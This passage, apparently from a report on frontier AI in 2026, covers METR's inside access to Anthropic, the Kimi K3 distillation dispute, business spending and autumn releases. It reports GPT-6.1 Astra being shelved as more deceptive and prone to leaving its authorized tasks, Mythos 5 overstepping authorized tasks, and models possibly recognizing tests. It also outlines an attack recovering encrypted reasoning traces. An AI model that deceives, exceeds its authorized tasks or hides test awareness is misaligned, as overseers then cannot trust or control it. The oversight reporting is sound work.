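In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees', so that they could examine training as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that they have company hardware and office space. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, a power it had over the October review, but it can require narrow redactions.

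Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that the arrangement would not provide real oversight. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and some of those employees work from the same research center as METR. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The October terms address the worry about publication but not about authority, since Anthropic presumably could end the agreement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

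METR's November work on automated research suggests how much outsiders can learn from such access. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe in that area, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR, Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is legitimate, but the redactions limit what the public gains from the access.

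Permanent access would help most with mistakes that evaluators can find by inspection. Evaluators who were already inside the company in the spring could have read test transcripts before a launch, or asked for more evidence before Anthropic chose the second version of Mythos 5. They would also have had months to prepare harder tasks, rather than a short period before release. But they would still have had no reliable way to tell whether a model that behaved well in a test had recognized that it was being tested.

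## July to December: how customers and competitors responded

Businesses were slow to move to Anthropic's new models, and many kept paying for versions several months old. Competitors offered similar performance for less money, and OpenAI cut some prices within a week of Opus 5's release. There is much less evidence that Anthropic's schedule affected when its rivals released models.

### The market at the end of July

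When Fable 5 launched, OpenAI's strongest model was GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6, came out on 9 July in three sizes: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the cheapest). Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that OpenAI had first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government told it to. In late June, the government was therefore restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

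On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though it had not yet released the weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open-weight model. Few customers own enough chips to run a model that size, so most would have to rent them or pay a company that hosts it. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights on 19 July and said it trailed only Fable 5.

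Google was less prominent at the top of the market that month. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index after Opus 5 came out, behind three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's Gemini models competed more strongly at the cheap end, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $1.50 per million output tokens.

| Model | Developer | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Intelligence Index | Cost per index task |
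|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5 | $25 | 61 | $2.03 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10 | $50 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about $5 | – | 59 | $1.54 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | – | $15 | about 57 | – |

The four models scored within about four points of each other, but their costs per task differed much more. Sol cost 24% less than Opus 5 and 44% less than Fable 5, and it was at least as good for some programming. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test, compared with 69.7% for Fable 5 and 68.8% for Opus 5. Sol and Opus 5 tied at 67 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, so a company that already used OpenAI's models had little reason to switch.

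K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Gordon gives output prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 cost 50% more per output token than Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but its price was less than a third of that of Fable 5, the model Moonshot compared it with.

#### How good Kimi K3 was

Moonshot's own claims about K3 were fairly modest. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quotes a statement on Moonshot's website that K3 still trails both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also reports that Moonshot's benchmarks place K3 behind Fable 5 and, on some tests, behind Sol. Gordon reports that K3 "substantially outperformed" Sol, but Moonshot's website is the better guide.

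In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for coding the front end, the part of a program that users see and click on, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also came second on the Vals AI index. But the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

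In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert estimated that the lead of American or closed models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in use by April, so a model that nearly matched Fable 5 in July was at least three months behind. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027.

### The accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5

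On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. He said Moonshot had developed an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale, and that the platform could quickly switch between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection". He gave no details of how the government knew.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which can give it some of that model's abilities without the same training. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some also distill other companies' models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for a model it released on 15 July.

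Kratsios objected only to distillation that is large, covert and aimed at proprietary technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) lists its signs as fraudulent accounts, ways around access limits, and violations of a US company's terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add firms to the Entity List, which would stop US companies from supplying them without a license.

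#### Whether there was enough time

Fable 5 was on public sale for only 19 days before K3 launched, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 to 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that the company had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian counted from 1 July and left out the four days in June. Even 19 days, or 37 counting from Fable 5's first launch, is very little time to develop a model of K3's size. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought the time was too short to collect the data, train a model on it and release the model.

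This is a strong objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's answers from the start, but a weaker one to the possibility that Moonshot used those answers only in the last stage of training, which can take days rather than months.

Moonshot could have collected enough answers in 19 days. Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks. At that rate, 19 days would yield about 13 million. Kratsios also wrote about US models in general, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling those models.

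Fable 5's safeguards against distillation would have made this harder, but researchers found a way around one protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypted the hidden reasoning that their models sent to customers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, described by Willison (2026), showed that outsiders could still recover it. The researchers passed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company and got that model to write out the reasoning. The companies have since blocked the attack. A determined company could therefore have obtained more than the visible answers, though the paper is no evidence that Moonshot used this method.

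In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought distillation from Claude, probably much of it from Fable, was clearly part of the explanation for K3 but "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of K3's gains to its size. His account seems the most plausible, but without the government's evidence it is still a guess. K3's weak cyber results don't settle whether it was distilled from Fable, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked most of the answers that would have taught another model to attack software.

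#### Whether distillation is theft

Some critics thought the accusation was wrong even if Moonshot had used Fable 5. Shen cites several AI experts who pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. CyberScoop adds that American developers trained their models largely on other people's writing from the internet, and that several are being sued over it. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that developers in both countries distill models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

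These arguments are about ownership. A company can still break a contract by opening false accounts, regardless of who owns the answers it collects. Breach of contract is a much narrower complaint than the "heist" of intellectual property that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, alleged.

American companies were also divided. On 24 July, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies published an open letter that defended open-weight models and called distillation a widely used technique. OpenAI signed it later, but Anthropic did not. On 27 July, Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

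When Dastin asked Dianne Penn about K3 on the day Opus 5 launched, she said it "remains to be seen" how open-weight models generally perform on the complicated real projects that people give Claude. Penn had an obvious interest in saying so, but Moonshot partly agreed. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot's launch announcement, in which the company admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. The delivery company DoorDash was using an earlier Kimi model, but for what its chief technology officer called "lower-level work".

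### What businesses paid for in July

Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, estimates AI adoption from its customers' bills. Willison reproduces Ramp's breakdown of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in July.

| Model | Released | Share of Anthropic spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 8.0% |
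| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 0.7% |

The shares add up to 63%. The rest may include subscriptions and other spending that Ramp could not assign to a model, so each model's real share could be higher. About a quarter of the spending in the table went to the models released in June and July.

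Businesses were slow to switch to newer models. In July they spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 was on sale all month at a lower list price. They also spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.7, which came out ten weeks later at the same price per token. One likely reason is that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder. Another is that companies have to test a new model on their own work before relying on it, and some probably skip a version. Opus 4.8's large share is weak evidence of slow switching, because it was the newest Opus model for most of the month.

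Opus 5 seems to have caught on quickly. It was available for only eight days of July, but if businesses spent evenly through the month, it accounted for about 14% of their Anthropic spending in those days, well above Fable 5's 8%. Some of that spending may have come from companies trying it out. But Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Opus 5 had overtaken Fable 5 in Ramp's data by late August.

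#### Why Fable 5 sold less than expected

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives a higher figure for Fable 5, 11.4% of the dollars businesses spent on Anthropic's models and 6% of the tokens. The data come from customers of Ramp's token-tracking product, who lean somewhat more toward technology than its usual sample, and this may explain some of the difference from 8.0%. Both figures are low for a company's best model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. In July, Fable 5 brought in about three quarters as much money as Sol.

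Fable 5 gained little share after that and was still at about 11% in late August, more than two months after launch. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) took this as a sign that companies no longer switch automatically to the newest model.

Analysts and Anthropic investors told Hammond that the main reasons were that the price was high and older models could do most of the work. That fits the benchmarks, where Fable 5's advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don’t need to operate at the frontier".

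Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also blamed the 30-day data retention rule. Anthropic announced that rule itself on 9 June, three days before the government acted, although Hammond's article attributes it to the Trump administration. The ban did hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth recovered after Fable 5 returned. By late August, customers cared more about price and performance than about the risk of another ban.

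Anthropic's annualized revenue still grew nearly sevenfold from the start of the year, to $65 billion in July, though the most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to over $40 billion, and Hammond's sources credited GPT-5.6. That cheaper flagship therefore seems to have done more for OpenAI than Fable 5 did for Anthropic.

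### Spending and prices from August to October

The share of US businesses on Ramp that pay for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models changed little between July and October. Anthropic's share was 43.5% in July, 43.8% in August and 44.8% in October, and OpenAI's was 39.7%, 39.8% and 40.6%. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by only 0.5% in October, the month after Anthropic released two new models. Releasing models more often did not bring in many new business customers, at least among businesses on Ramp.

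Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* calculates that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in the period after August. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from companies choosing cheaper models. Some companies had set company-wide defaults that steered staff away from Opus, Fable and Sol. Those three families' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%.

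Either that shift did not last, or it affected tokens more than spending. In October, the most expensive model families, which by then included OpenAI's Astra, took 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7%. This figure combines both companies' models, so it doesn't measure how many businesses had moved to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

Chinese models took few customers directly. In mid-July, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible damage to OpenAI or Anthropic. After August, 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI used platforms that offer open-weight models. That figure overstates the use of open-weight models, because the same platforms also sell access to closed ones. K3 could still have affected prices, because a cheap alternative gives customers a reason to ask for a discount or choose a smaller Claude model.

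#### OpenAI's price cuts

On 30 July, six days after Opus 5 came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and Luna by 80%. Luna now cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Its input price had been the same as that of Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and was now a fifth of it.

OpenAI attributed the price cuts to its own engineering. It had used Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models, which reduced the cost of serving them by 20%. That saving would be enough to explain Terra's price cut, but Luna's 80% cut needs a further explanation, such as a decision to accept lower profits to win customers. Competition from Google and the Chinese developers is at least as likely a reason as Opus 5, because Luna competes with small, cheap models and none of Anthropic's summer releases was in that part of the market.

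In The Decoder's view, Anthropic was also under pressure from competitors, and used Opus 5 to respond to the prices of Sol and the Chinese models. Opus 5 kept the existing Opus price, so it could only have been a response in the sense of offering more for the same money. Anthropic's decision on 10 August to make Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent is more likely to have been a response to competitors' prices, since it came 11 days after OpenAI's cuts and canceled a planned increase.

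### Releases from September to November

All three American companies released stronger models in the autumn, and OpenAI also held one back.

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Reuters reports that the company has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place on the Intelligence Index, with access for selected users only |
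| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Neon |

Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. These intervals are normal for Anthropic's larger models and close to the usual gap of about 60 days between Opus releases. Anthropic did not keep releasing Fable and Opus models at the earlier pace of three launches in 45 days.

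The models improved quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. Opus 4.8 had scored 160 in May. The 14-point gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2 is about as much as the record usually rose in a year, though part of it reflects the step up from Opus to the Mythos class. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later.

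Google had the fastest release schedule that autumn. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks and ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. Anthropic had released three models in its own six-week run, one fewer than Google, though Carbon was at first open only to selected users.

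#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

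It is fair to say that Mythos 5 also had trouble staying within authorized tasks in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer. OpenAI found the problem in its own model before release and withheld the model, while Anthropic's tests had not revealed how serious the problem was in Mythos 5. OpenAI had incidents of its own in July, which gave it a good idea of what to look for by September, so this doesn't show that its testing was better in general.

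In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The company has an interest in sounding careful, but it did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed a test. This did not delay its top model for very long, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

### Whether Anthropic's pace influenced its rivals

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's release schedule caused OpenAI, Google or Moonshot to release a model earlier or later. The timing of a few releases is suggestive. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came out around the same time as Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Neon came out nine days after it. But companies that each release a major model every month or two will often do so within days of each other by chance.

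Other causes are better documented. The government delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, and failed alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. K3 was probably far along when Fable 5 first went on sale, for the same reason it is hard to believe that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5's answers.

People inside the companies think competition affects their pace. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison summarizes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with progress that AI itself is speeding up. The pressure they describe comes from the whole industry, so a company could feel it without reacting to any particular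 Anthropic launch.

Competitive pressure had limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had good commercial reasons to go ahead, since Anthropic had released two strong models within the previous month and was preparing to sell shares to the public.
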